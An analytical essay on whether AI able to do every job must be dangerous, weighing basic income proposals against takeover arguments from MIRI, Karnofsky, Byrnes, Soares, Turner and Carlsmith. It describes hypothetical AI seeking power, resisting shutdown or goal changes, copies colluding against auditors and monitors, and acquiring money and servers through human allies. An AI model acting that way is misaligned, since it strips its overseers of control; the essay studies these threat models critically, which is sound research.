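# Whether AI able to do every job must be dangerous

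## The claim, its terms and the basic income scenario

Artificial intelligence (AI) may one day be able to do all the work that people now do for pay. Several heads of AI companies expect this and suggest that everyone could then live partly or wholly on a share of what the machines produce. Critics answer that AI able to do every job would also be able to take control from the people it works for, so this peaceful future may never come about. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California, expects superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field) to kill everyone if companies build it with anything like present methods. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, forecasts prosperity.

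The debate conflates three questions: whether AI of this kind could do catastrophic harm, whether it would, and whether people would stay secure even if it always obeyed. The answers can differ. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, thinks that a large population of very capable AI systems would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. But in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he denies that theory alone can show that it would choose to.

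### What the technology leaders have said

In November 2023 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, told Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, that "the AI will be able to do everything" and that nobody would need a job. Taylor's (2023) *Elon Musk says AI will create a future* reported this along with his warning that AI might wipe out humanity. Two years later Fortune (2025) quoted his guess that money will eventually "stop being relevant". His most concrete proposal is a post of 17 April 2026 on X, reprinted in Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'*. In it he calls a "universal HIGH INCOME", paid by cheque from the federal government, "the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI". He argues that prices would not rise because machines would add goods far faster than the government added money. Fox Business' *Musk predicts AI will create 'universal high income'*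 reports that he gave the benign scenario an 80% chance and said that in the negative one "all bets are off".

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has changed his proposal over the years. He funded a trial that gave participants 1,000 dollars a month for three years. In a 2021 blog post quoted in the Canadian magazine The Walrus, he wrote that people would still have jobs, though many of them would create little economic value as we now think of it. He has also called for "universal extreme wealth for all", a phrase that Wilkins sets beside Musk's in *Experts Growing Worried About World in Which AI Takes Your Job*. Small (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says AI Will Soon Cause Widespread Job Loss* that by April 2026 Altman was proposing a national fund, partly funded by AI companies, that would pay citizens directly, and a shift of taxes from payrolls to capital gains. A month later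 he told The Atlantic that fixed cash payments alone would not be enough. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, describes him as now favouring an ownership stake or a share of computing power for every citizen. According to *Lidé kvůli AI pracovat nepřestanou, naopak budou ještě víc zaneprázdněni*, in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny, he denies that AI will let people stop working.

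Amodei has written about income after work at more length, and with more doubt. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he allowed that the answer might be as simple as a large universal basic income, but suspected that this would "only be a small part of a solution". His 2026 essay predicts flatly that "in the end AI will be able to do everything", and it recommends progressive taxation, perhaps aimed at AI companies. According to a later essay, which Knight quotes, if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour by a large amount, a significant fraction of workers will probably need long-term income support, and taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains could pay for a basic income. In May 2026, however, Fortune (2026) reported him talking about jobs that change and multiply, with the caveat that AI moves faster than past technologies did.

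The picture of a peaceful future in which machines do everything and everyone lives comfortably on a monthly payment combines remarks by Musk, Altman and Amodei. None of the three promises all of it. Musk gives it a probability, Altman expects people to go on working, and most of Amodei's 2026 essay is about dangers.

They also disagree about what people would receive. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, defines universal basic income as "a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone". Mureithi has in mind a basic level of security, but a future without wages calls for a much larger payment, enough to replace them. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, list the main alternatives to cash. Under universal basic services, the state provides food, housing and other necessities free of charge. Under universal basic capital,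 each citizen owns shares and lives on the dividends. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns the shares and passes on the dividends. Altman's ownership stake belongs with the last two, and it partly answers Wilkins's complaint that the monthly cheque leaves open who owns the wealth AI creates.

### Tasks, jobs and full automation

A task is a piece of work with a recognisable result, such as drafting a contract or changing a dressing. A job is a set of tasks that an employer pays one person to carry out and take responsibility for. It usually includes much that no job description lists, such as noticing that something has gone wrong or deciding what can wait. A machine can therefore take over many of a job's tasks without eliminating the job. Amodei illustrates this with the history of farming. When machines do 90% of a job, the worker can do ten times as much of the remaining 10%,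 so the same labour yields ten times the output, and wages may well rise. Employment in the trade collapses only when machines do almost everything, as combine harvesters now do, and people then move to other trades.

Full automation is the state in which AI systems and robots can do every paid job at least as well and as cheaply as people, so displaced workers have no other trade to move to. The cost condition matters because employers would still hire people for tasks where AI remained expensive, even if it surpassed people at everything. This follows from what economists call comparative advantage, the principle that the weaker producer finds work wherever the stronger one has something more valuable to do. In his 2024 essay, Amodei expected this to keep people employed even for a little while after the arrival of AI that outdoes Nobel Prize winners. By 2026 he was less sure. He argued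 that if AI is thousands of times more productive than a person, the trouble of dealing with people could outweigh the value of their work.

Full automation refers to what AI can do, and AI may be able to do every job long before it actually does. Laws, habits and customers' tastes can keep people in work that machines could take over. Reason points out that employers still use people for many jobs they could automate, and expects the human liking for human company to sustain paid work indefinitely. Amodei allows for only a temporary delay. He suspects that AI technically capable of most or all jobs will exist in much less than five years, but he gives the disruption of half of entry-level office jobs one to five years because many firms are slow to adopt new tools. The delay matters because arguments about danger start from what AI can do, while wages disappear only when employers actually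 replace people. Dangerous abilities could therefore exist for years before anyone depends on a basic income.

"AI can do every job" is also ambiguous about how many systems are involved. It may mean that a single system can do every job, or that for every job there is some system that can do it, even if each system can do only one job. The first claim implies the second, but not the reverse. Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" fits the first meaning, since companies would run millions of copies of one general model, which could work separately or together.

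AI that could do only office work would fall short of full automation, because nurses, plumbers and most builders would still have jobs. The AI that Amodei describes has no body and does what a person can do at a computer, although it could direct existing robots and design new ones. In 2024 he thought that people would keep an advantage in the physical world for a significant time, but two years later he expected physical work to give them only "some time", because capable AI would speed up the development of robots. He is unsure whether AI would need a physical presence to gain control, since many people already act on behalf of someone they have never met.

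### Two definitions of general AI

Definitions of "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, differ, though writers often treat the term as another name for AI that can do every job. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, uses the term for systems that can do on their own what ambitious adults do, including founding and running companies, doing research, learning new skills, and operating an unfamiliar robot after very little practice.

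The charter's standard is output at "most" work, so people could still be better at a sizeable minority of it, including commanding an army or running a ministry. A large collection of specialised systems might also meet that standard. Byrnes's standard is versatility. A system that readily learns new skills can also learn occupations that nobody has yet invented, so displaced workers could not rely on new kinds of jobs as they usually have. Running a company also already requires raising money, winning people over and keeping to a plan for years against rivals. Anyone who starts from Byrnes's definition has therefore granted much of what the critics need, while someone who starts from the charter can still ask them to argue for it.

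### The argument from jobs to danger

Put in order, the critics' argument has five steps.

1. Some paid jobs require capacities that could do great harm. Generals plan campaigns, security engineers find weaknesses in computer systems, virologists handle pathogens, and political strategists change minds.
2. AI that can do every job has all of these capacities.
3. Together, these capacities are enough to take control away from the rest of humanity.
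4. The AI systems would try to take control, or some person or group would use them to do so.
5. Nothing would stop the attempt, whether human defenders, other AI systems or safeguards in the systems themselves.

If all five steps hold, full automation ends in catastrophe. Steps 1 to 3 are about what AI could do. The meaning of step 2, which sounds like a truism, depends on the number of systems. If each occupation has its own system, all the capacities exist somewhere, but perhaps no single system has them all. Step 4 combines two different dangers. One is a failure of alignment, the match between what an AI system tries to do and what its developers or users intend. The other can arise even with perfect alignment, if the intentions are those of a dictator. Amodei lists these separately, as "autonomy risks" and "misuse for seizing power". He also lists a danger missing from the five steps,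 which is that even peaceful and obedient AI could take away people's economic leverage, meaning the power they have because others need their work.

The "must" in the title question has at least three readings. On the logical reading, harmless AI that can do every job is a contradiction, like a married bachelor, and a single consistent description of such AI would refute the claim. On the practical reading, such AI is conceivable, but companies cannot reach it given how they actually train AI and compete with one another, and showing a workable route would refute the claim. On the third reading, catastrophe is highly probable but not certain, and the dispute is about evidence and odds. Amodei rejects the idea that misalignment is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles", yet he calls it "a real risk with a measurable probability". His position rules out the logical reading and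 rules out reaching a high probability by theory alone, but it doesn't rule out reaching one by observation. Musk's 80%, whatever its basis, also belongs to the third reading.

### The conditions of the basic income scenario

In the basic income scenario, AI does all the work, harms nobody and stays under human authority, while people live on payments funded by its output. The scenario requires six conditions to hold at once.

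1. AI can do every job.
2. AI systems do not seek power for themselves.
3. No person or group seizes power with their help.
4. Their output can pay everyone an income that replaces wages.
5. The payments last, even though employers no longer need anyone's work.
6. AI does not soon move far beyond this stage.

The first condition is also the starting point of the argument for danger, which is why critics think the scenario undermines itself. The second and third contradict step 4. The fourth and fifth are separate conditions, because a society rich enough to pay everyone might still stop paying. The sixth concerns time, because a scenario in which people live securely beside machines that match them describes a lasting way of life only if the machines continue to roughly match them.

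A critic who calls this scenario incoherent may mean one of several things. The most serious charge is that the scenario is contradictory, so its conditions could not all be true even for a day. For instance, if the ability to do every job strictly implied a drive for power, the first condition would exclude the second. A lesser charge is that the scenario is unstable, meaning that its conditions could all hold for a while but the situation would tend to bring about its own end. Trammell and Ho report a common worry about stability, that a basic income relies on a "fragile equilibrium" in which the state goes on supporting citizens whose labour has become comparatively worthless. They reply that no law of nature rules out such support continuing indefinitely, and that rich countries already make large transfers to the elderly and the disabled.

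Finally, the scenario may be consistent, and stable once it exists, but unlikely to come about, because all six conditions must hold. If each had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance of all six would be 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53%; at 80% each, it would be about 26%. The conditions are surely not independent, though. For example, AI systems that do not seek power might also refuse to help a dictator seize it. The second condition would then make the third more likely, and multiplying the separate chances would give too low a figure.

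## Why doing every job could give AI the means to take control

The first three steps of the critics' argument are only about what AI would be able to do. All three could be true even if no AI system ever tried to harm anyone, so someone who believes in the basic income scenario could accept them and rely on AI systems behaving well. Holden Karnofsky, an American grantmaker who writes the blog Cold Takes, thinks the ability is reason enough to worry. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) uses "defeat" literally, to mean that people "could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". Karnofsky argues that very few things on Earth could end civilisation if they tried, and that anyone who wants to add another should have to explain why it would be safe.

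### What eight jobs require

Most skills that employers pay for are also useful outside work. The table lists eight occupations that AI could fill under full automation.

| Occupation | What the job requires | What the same capacity allows outside the job |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Raising money, recruiting people and keeping to a plan for years against rivals | Building an organisation for any purpose, including a hidden one |
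| Scientist | Finding out how things work and designing what nobody has made before | Inventing weapons against which others have no defence |
| Security engineer | Finding weaknesses in computer systems before intruders do | Entering and controlling other people's systems |
| Negotiator | Judging what people want and fear, and bringing them to agree | Winning allies, deceiving opponents and dividing them |
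| Soldier | Using force against people who resist | Seizing places and holding them |
| Police officer | Watching, identifying and detaining people | Suppressing opposition |
| Civil servant | Keeping records, applying rules and issuing payments and permits | Deciding in practice who gets money or permission |
| Power-plant operator | Keeping a vital supply running and knowing when to cut it off | Withholding something on which everyone depends |

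MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to the subject, argues that the same inner workings that make an AI system useful could also make it dangerous, so engineers could not remove the danger and keep the usefulness. Behaviour that looks like "power-seeking" in one setting, it says, would look like "good hustle" in another.

The upper half of the table resembles an older list, summarised by Karnofsky, of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "cognitive superpowers". These are the abilities with which a superintelligence might overcome humanity: improving AI, breaking into software, manipulating people, generating wealth, planning and developing weapons. People already do all of these for a living. But Bostrom meant abilities vastly beyond those of humans, while a job requires only professional competence, which would not enable a negotiator to talk a country into surrender. So the eight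 jobs show that AI would have the right kinds of ability, but the critics still have to show that it would have enough. MIRI argues that each system would be far better than a person, and Karnofsky argues that there would be enormous numbers of them.

The last four occupations matter for a different reason, which is that they give power to whoever holds the post. Many people could learn to run the control room of a power plant, but an operator has power over a city only by working in one. Soldiers, police officers and civil servants also need to hold a post to use its power. AI could be able to do these jobs for years before anyone appointed it to one, if anyone ever did.

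### Generality and the advantages of computers

MIRI's argument starts with the generality of the AI that the leading companies say they want to build, which could do anything a person can do, from theoretical physics to handling a delicate social situation. A single such system would have the skills of all eight occupations and could combine them without the meetings, reports and misunderstandings that slow a human organisation.

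MIRI then argues that the system's abilities would go well beyond a human's, because computers already outdo brains at the basic operations of computing. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, although today's computers use far more energy than a brain for comparable work. Computers can also have vastly more working memory and storage. Existing systems write prose and code orders of magnitude faster than any person, and MIRI sees no reason they would lose that speed advantage once their work is as good as the best experts'. Computers are also easier to enlarge. The width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain, but connecting ten times as many chips is sometimes enough to give an AI system ten times the computing power.

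MIRI concludes from these advantages that a superintelligence would be at least as capable as a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. Such a nation would do about two hundred years' worth of thinking in a week. MIRI expects a superintelligence to win a war for the same reason that a modern army would defeat an eleventh-century one. It could also prepare many different attacks at once, and only one would have to succeed.

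MIRI's factor of ten thousand is an illustration. It could not be calculated directly from the speed of transistors, because a language model needs an enormous number of switching operations to produce a single sentence. MIRI concedes that thinking is only part of research. A car that is a hundred times faster does not make grocery shopping a hundred times faster, since the traffic and the time in the shop remain. But MIRI replies that fast thinkers would find ways to run fewer tests. Software developers at Google try out several designs a day because testing takes little time and effort, while designers of space probes plan and simulate at length so that they need few real trials. MIRI expects a very fast AI system to treat every project like a space probe, and to prefer small machinery on which experiments run quickly. The time saved must vary between fields. Simulation already replaces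 many tests in the design of computer chips, but a trial of a new drug has to wait to see how patients respond.

MIRI uses the board game Go to illustrate how far machines can surpass people. AlphaGo Zero, a program given no human games to study, went from no knowledge of Go to playing better than any person in three days. Go suits computers unusually well, though. A program can play millions of games against itself and determine with certainty who won each one, while there is no such definite score for running a ministry.

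MIRI also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who asks his audience to imagine the world as a larger chessboard on which machines will one day make better moves than people. But both sides in chess start with the same pieces, while people would start with all the factories, weapons, courts and bank accounts. A strong chess player can lose to a weak one after giving up enough pieces, and the analogy doesn't show how large a disadvantage a machine's greater skill could overcome.

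### Karnofsky's count of copies

Karnofsky assumes that AI systems are only about as capable as people, not smarter, and asks how many of them there would be. His answer depends on the fact that training a model, which means developing it from data, takes far more computation than running it. The computers that trained the model can therefore run a very large number of copies as soon as training ends.

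He took his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, known as "biological anchors", choosing values that fit an early arrival of such AI, around 2036. He assumed it would be a single system able to do whatever a person can do working remotely at a computer. Training would take 10^30 arithmetic operations, and running one copy would take 10^14 operations per second. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10^16 seconds of work. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so the amount of computation used for training could run one copy for roughly 300 million years, or 300 million copies for one year.

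That is more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, more than a hundred times the American armed forces including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky saw this as a starting point. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and those doing AI research, which is one of the jobs, could find ways to run more copies on the same machines. He thought the number might quickly reach billions.

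Both inputs were guesses, and the result changes in proportion to each. Karnofsky assumed that running a copy would take about a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate. With her figure and the same training run, the number of copies falls to about 30 million. But he notes that using all of her central assumptions would delay such AI and raise the number. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) call the number of copies an inadequate measure of what AI systems can achieve together in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, because useful work requires memory, energy, maintenance, local information and permissions as well as computation. A company that suddenly had 300 million extra remote workers would struggle to find sensible tasks for them within the year.

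In September 2026 Anthropic published a count of its agents, AI systems that carry out a series of actions towards a goal. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, for Bloomberg, puts the number at over 30,000. This is a ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's 300 million, but Karnofsky estimated the most that the hardware for one future training run could support, while Anthropic counted only what it ran on one platform, leaving out everything its customers ran. Its agents were not complete remote workers either, since the company said that its model Claude did not yet work fully autonomously in any area of AI research it had measured. The count cannot confirm Karnofsky's 2022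 estimate, but it does show that a single company now routinely runs tens of thousands of agents at once, which was a thought experiment in 2022.

### Machine or new species

*Four Ways Econ Makes People Dumber re: Future AI* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that training in economics hides the danger of AI. An economist might say that even AI systems strong enough to overpower people would do better by trading with us, because of comparative advantage. Economists also divide the sources of production into labour, which people perform, and capital, which people own. Because AI is not flesh and blood, they class it as capital, along with injection-moulding machines, which nobody expects to wipe out humanity and run the world. But AI as versatile as Byrnes's definition requires is more like labour in most of the ways that matter.

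Byrnes supports this with an argument about markets. Economists hold that a growing population does not run out of work, because more people also find more to do. They also hold that products become cheaper as manufacturers make more of them and learn from experience. AI would be both a worker and a product. Building more of it would make it cheaper, and cheaper AI could be used profitably for more work, which would justify building still more. Byrnes concludes that there is no stable price at which this growth would stop. Shortages of chips or electricity could slow it for a time. He compares this growth to that of humanity, which went from a few thousand individuals to eight billion by exploiting one opportunity after another. The comparison explains why he calls such AI a new intelligent species, eventually "faster, smarter, better-coordinated, and more numerous than humans".

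Byrnes objects that textbooks compare trade only with isolation. Trade is better than isolation, but a strong party can also choose what he describes as "killing people and taking their stuff". MIRI makes the same objection to comparative advantage, using horses as an example. After the car was invented, people replaced their horses rather than continuing to "trade" with them, and turned the surplus animals into glue.

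Horses never owned anything and could not bargain, so the example is looser than it looks, but the logical point is sound. Comparative advantage implies that two parties gain from trade if each keeps its property, but not that the stronger will let the weaker keep it. That depends on how much the stronger would lose by taking it, through fighting, damage to whatever it hoped to get, the reaction of others and the loss of future trade. Between human states, these losses are often too great to make taking it worthwhile. They shrink as the weaker side loses the means to resist and has less to sell, and full automation would weaken people in both ways.

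Byrnes's argument removes a reason to feel safe, but it does not show that AI would attack. For that, AI systems would also need aims of their own that people's land, energy or obedience could serve, and economics cannot settle whether they would have any. Byrnes does not object to economists who expect no AI able to do every job in the next ten years, provided that they state this as an assumption.

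### Why human workers do not take over

Human workers together already have every capacity in the table. They hold all the weapons and run all the power plants, and no government could withstand them if they acted together. Yet they have never taken over the world. They want different things, and many of them, such as auditors, judges and journalists, are paid to check on the others. To take control, workers who can do every job must also share a goal and act on it before anyone stops them.

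The more people a plot to take control needs, the greater the risk of exposure normally is. If a plot needs 500 people, and each independently has a 1% chance of informing the police, the chance that all of them keep quiet is 0.99 to the 500th power, or about 0.7%. This risk protects societies against their own soldiers and officials.

Copies of one AI model have the same training and so much the same tendencies. If one copy would join a plot, the others probably would too. In the extreme case, where all copies react alike, a plot with 500 members has the same 99% chance of staying secret as a plot with one, instead of the 0.7% it would have if its members decided independently. This similarity also weakens supervision, because a copy auditing another is likely to have the same blind spots. If AI did every job, a few models could replace the separate judgements of billions of people. Daniel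 Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI development, told Luisa Rodriguez in a podcast interview that if between one and five companies each run a million copies of their few smartest systems, "there's basically 10 minds" making almost all the decisions.

Similar tendencies do not amount to a common purpose, however. If two copies of the same model work for opposite sides in a lawsuit and each aims to win for its own client, they are opponents despite their identical training. Their aims would not conflict only if both wanted the same outcome, whoever brought it about. Whether copies share a purpose therefore depends more on which kind of aim training produces than on how many copies there are. Coordination also takes skill, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn that it may be unreliable among parallel copies. Incidents in 2026 in which many agents acted together, such as the break-in at the AI company Hugging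 Face that Ghaffary mentions, offer early evidence about how well agents coordinate.

Karnofsky assumes, rather than argues, that AI systems would cooperate: he supposes that people, "for some weird reason", keep building systems that band together against them, and asks what would happen next. His reply to those who expect rival companies and governments to keep one another's AI in check also depends largely on this assumption. He writes that such a balance would not help if the systems had different goals from humans and were willing to work together, since only the total strength of humans and of AI would then matter. But systems from rival developers might have aims as different from one another's as from ours, and some might side with people. Full automation would be much more dangerous if a handful of very similar models did the work than if thousands of dissimilar ones did.

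Companies can also replace the checks that human colleagues provide with new ones. At Anthropic, according to Mint, an automatic monitor examines every action by internal agents before it takes effect. In August 2026 it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 20,000 in total. Whether such a monitor can replace a suspicious colleague depends on how independent it is of the agents it checks.

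### Access to machines, money and weapons

Sienicki and Sienicki (October 2026) examine how AI might cause a catastrophe and which barriers would have to fail for that to happen. They hold that intelligence alone does not establish a risk to civilisation. A system may excel at mathematics or software engineering and still have little influence outside the setting in which people use it.

One proposed formula gives the potential of an AI system to cause large effects by itself as Π = g(C, A, X, P, S). C is capability, and A is autonomy, meaning how far the system can choose and carry out actions without human approval. X is access to the outside world through tools, accounts or people who follow its advice. P is persistence, or how long its activity continues, and S is strategic competence, the skill of anticipating opponents and adapting to them. Harm by a misaligned system also depends on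 the gap between its behaviour and its developers' intentions, and on the weakness of the safeguards. The function g is deliberately left unspecified, so the formula cannot give a probability, but it is useful as a list of what an argument from job skills leaves out.

AI that can do every job has capability and strategic competence by definition, since generals and chief executives need both. The other three depend largely on the employer, who decides whether the system may act without approval, which accounts and machines it may use, and how long it keeps running. Two identical models can pose very different risks if one runs in a sealed test environment and the other has the passwords to a bank's payment system.

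The critics answer that a skilled AI system could gain access to money, computers and weapons. Money is the easiest to get, because a system with the skills of a well-paid trader or engineer could earn it. Computers are harder. Karnofsky grants that the risk of someone switching off the servers would hinder hostile AI, but he expects a large population of systems to find human allies who would rent servers and hold property for them. He thinks keeping the number of AI systems small would not remove the danger, because any large stock of rentable hardware could run many more copies of a system that escaped. Weapons are the hardest to get, because states guard them closely and most rich people could not buy an army. MIRI's argument here relies on the invention of new technology, which requires laboratories, materials and time.

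Each of these steps takes effort and leaves traces, and banks, landlords and police have long experience of stopping clever people who attempt them. These obstacles would do a lot to stop AI systems of roughly human ability. MIRI replies that people could foresee a hundred ways for a superintelligence to attack and still miss most of the possibilities. Sienicki and Sienicki want separate evidence for each step from ability to catastrophe, and such evidence is scarce for systems that do not yet exist. They add that extinction needs more explanation than loss of control does, because people live scattered across the world and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees. The distinction matters little for the basic income scenario, which requires AI to stay under human authority and so fails once people permanently lose control.

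The basic income scenario also weakens the objection that an AI able to do every job may have no access to anything. In that scenario, AI actually does every job, so people have already given it access to bank accounts, factories, control rooms and the offices that issue payments. If people have also handed over police and military jobs, it has weapons too. These systems could take control without escaping, raising money or recruiting anyone if they stopped following instructions together. Safety would then depend on whether the systems ever came to share an aim that conflicts with ours, and on which jobs people had refused to hand over.

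## Whether skill at long projects brings a drive for power

AI systems that could take control might still never try to. Some critics think this is unlikely for any system able to run a company or a research programme for years, because the habits that make it good at such work would also make it resist anyone who interrupted it. Nate Soares of MIRI makes this case in a short post, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He argues that doing well at long tasks and acting as if one wants things are "more-or-less the same fact", so the first without the second would be a contradiction, or at least extremely surprising.

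By "wanting" he means only what an observer could judge from behaviour. A system wants an outcome in this sense if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, changing course when obstacles appear. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might well start talking about a blender's goals if it spat out the oranges inside it, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, whatever the mechanism. A plainer term for such behaviour is "goal-directed".

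### A month of setbacks

Suppose a refrigerator maker tells an AI system to open a factory in a country where the company has never worked. In the first week of a bad month, the land registry sends a letter about a boundary. The system has to recognise that this letter threatens the whole project, because it means another family claims the site. It decides to build elsewhere rather than buy the family out or go to court. The new site lies outside the area that the electricity permit covers, so the system applies for another. In the second week, the only manufacturer of a suitable transformer announces a ten-month delay. The system finds a used one abroad and rearranges the construction schedule so the builders can keep working until it arrives. Then the building contractor goes bankrupt with the foundations half laid, and in the last week the currency falls by 12%, which puts the imported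 machines over budget.

Nobody could have written instructions for all this in advance. The system's responses have little in common except that each brings the company nearer to a working factory. A system that followed up whatever each surprise suggested might spend the month on clever work, such as researching the history of the boundary dispute, and build nothing. The core of the argument is that an agent that reaches distant targets in a world full of surprises must keep returning to them, because an agent that drifts towards a new target at every obstacle will not reliably reach its original one.

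Research requires the same thing, and nobody knows at the start what the work will involve. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, another statement of the argument, adds that an AI system doing novel science would have to learn new facts and skills along the way. The system that finishes the project would therefore differ from the one its developers tested.

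MIRI illustrates goal-directed behaviour with the chess program Stockfish, which changes its plans when an opponent's move spoils them but never goes easy out of fairness or mercy. MIRI thinks long projects require the same combination of flexible means and a fixed end. It cites OpenAI's o1 as some evidence, because o1 did more long-term planning than earlier language models and also acted more tenaciously. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, a preliminary study from 2025, tested a related idea with short, simple tasks that measure traits such as persistence and adaptability. Scores on a simple adaptability task correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of software repairs. That fits Soares's claim, although repairing software is a far smaller undertaking than opening a factory, and being adaptable is not the same as resisting interruption.

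Arguments that AI will need some human capacity because people use it for the same task have a poor record, as Carlsmith (2021) notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a long report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The self-driving cars of 2021, for example, had little of the broad understanding of their surroundings that one might have expected them to need. The factory job, however, does seem to require goal-directed behaviour, because the employer defines the job by its result, and only a system that keeps that result in view can respond sensibly to a month like this one. A system that can do every job must therefore be capable of goal-directed behaviour, at least while it is at work, unless several more limited systems can share the job.

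Suppose head office cancels the factory the next month. Soares expects a system that is good at getting around obstacles but has the wrong goal to treat people who try to shut it down as another obstacle. MIRI makes the same point with a system whose goal is to move a ball up a hill, for which a person in the way is an obstacle just as a wall is.

But a system with either of two goals could have done the month's work. It might aim at a working factory, or at a working factory for as long as head office wants one. Either system would have found the used transformer and dealt with the bankruptcy. Only the first has any reason to resist the cancellation, because the second no longer aims to build the factory once head office cancels it. Soares's definition covers both systems, and would even cover one that pursued whatever its manager typed in each morning. His argument supports the claim that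 skill at long projects brings persistence, but it doesn't establish which goal the system will pursue.

Soares fills this gap by further claiming that a system trained towards one target may end up pursuing others that merely accompanied it during training. He admits he offers even less argument for this. Aliens watching early humans might have concluded that humans were trying to leave as many descendants as possible. The invention of birth control showed that humans had been pursuing food, warmth, friendship and other things that used to lead to descendants. Similarly, a system trained on hundreds of successful factory openings might come to care about factories, approval, or something for which people have no word.

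### Instrumental goals

Money, information and staying in operation help an agent achieve many different aims. When an agent seeks them for that reason, they are called instrumental goals. Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would tend to pursue such goals. Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 and called it "instrumental convergence", because agents with very different final goals would converge on similar means. Carlsmith, following Bostrom and Omohundro, lists five of these means: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, thinking better, developing better technology and acquiring resources.

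MIRI's argument that a system would try to keep running and keep its current goal doesn't assume any instinct for survival. A system working on a factory can't continue if it is switched off, and almost any goal is more likely to be achieved if the system keeps running. If someone gives the system a different goal, it will stop working on the factory, which is a loss as judged by its current goal. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) grants that AI systems would have no reason to share the human lust for power, since they did not evolve as people did. It adds that they would not automatically acquire fairness or compassion either, and that more resources help with nearly every goal. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page from the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accordingly describes the danger as indifference rather than malice.

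Carlsmith gives a simple example from an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned reward only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them, yet both teams learned to take control of the objects because this helped them earn reward. The hiders locked away ramps they had no direct use for, which kept the seekers from using them to climb over the walls. Carlsmith notes, however, that it is unclear how much planning the agents did, and that the researchers were not trying to discourage this behaviour.

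### What Turner and colleagues proved

It sounds almost true by definition that power is useful for most goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of this claim for Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds with a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which determines the probabilities of the next state. A reward function gives each state a number for how good it is for the agent. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as any policy could.

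They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the state, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. V* is the most reward an agent starting in s can collect, with later rewards discounted by γ. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s, because the agent is already there and has no control over it. E is the average over possible reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

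The main theorem is about agents that maximise their average reward in the very long run, so only the states where they end up matter to them. It compares two sets of possible destinations, one of which contains a copy of the other and usually something more. For any reward function, if the same rewards are shuffled among the states in every possible way, the larger set contains a best destination in at least as many of the shuffles as the smaller set does. The theorem also requires some further conditions on how the destinations overlap.

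Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave. Suppose the factory system could end up off, running a factory in the north or running one in the south, and these endings have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. There are six ways to assign the rewards. Being off gets the 3 in two of them, so an optimal agent avoids shutdown in the other four. With 999 alternatives to shutdown and a different reward for each ending, it would avoid shutdown in 999 of every 1,000 assignments. Turner and colleagues apply the result to the video game Pac-Man. Most reward functions make it optimal for the player to avoid dying immediately, even though most of them don't resemble the game's real score.

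This theorem may not apply to a company's AI system. It covers optimal policies, and systems trained for complicated environments are rarely optimal. It also assumes a finite world whose state the agent can observe completely, while the factory system learned about the other family only from a letter. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to extend to more realistic cases, but they did not prove this. They also describe an environment where seeking power is a detour for most reward functions.

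The largest gap is in the word "most", because the theorem counts every shuffle of the rewards equally, whereas developers choose rewards on purpose. Most arrangements of the letters in a sentence are gibberish, but that is little evidence about what a careful writer will produce. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but warn that rewards that don't encourage bad power-seeking may be hard to find. They also say that nobody yet understands formally when agents that seek power in their sense would take it from others. An agent can keep its options open without taking away anyone else's. They conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, but this is not part of the theorem.

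The theorem is an argument against the view that only an agent with human instincts would avoid being switched off. But it doesn't give a probability of this for any system a company might build.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith regards instrumental convergence as an empirical claim and can imagine a system that plans in pursuit of a bad goal but never considers plans that involve seeking power. His example is an AI system that runs an electrical grid and sends electricity to only one of two towns during certain storms. This behavior is misaligned and possibly very harmful, but the system need not try to capture more computers or prevent engineers from replacing it.

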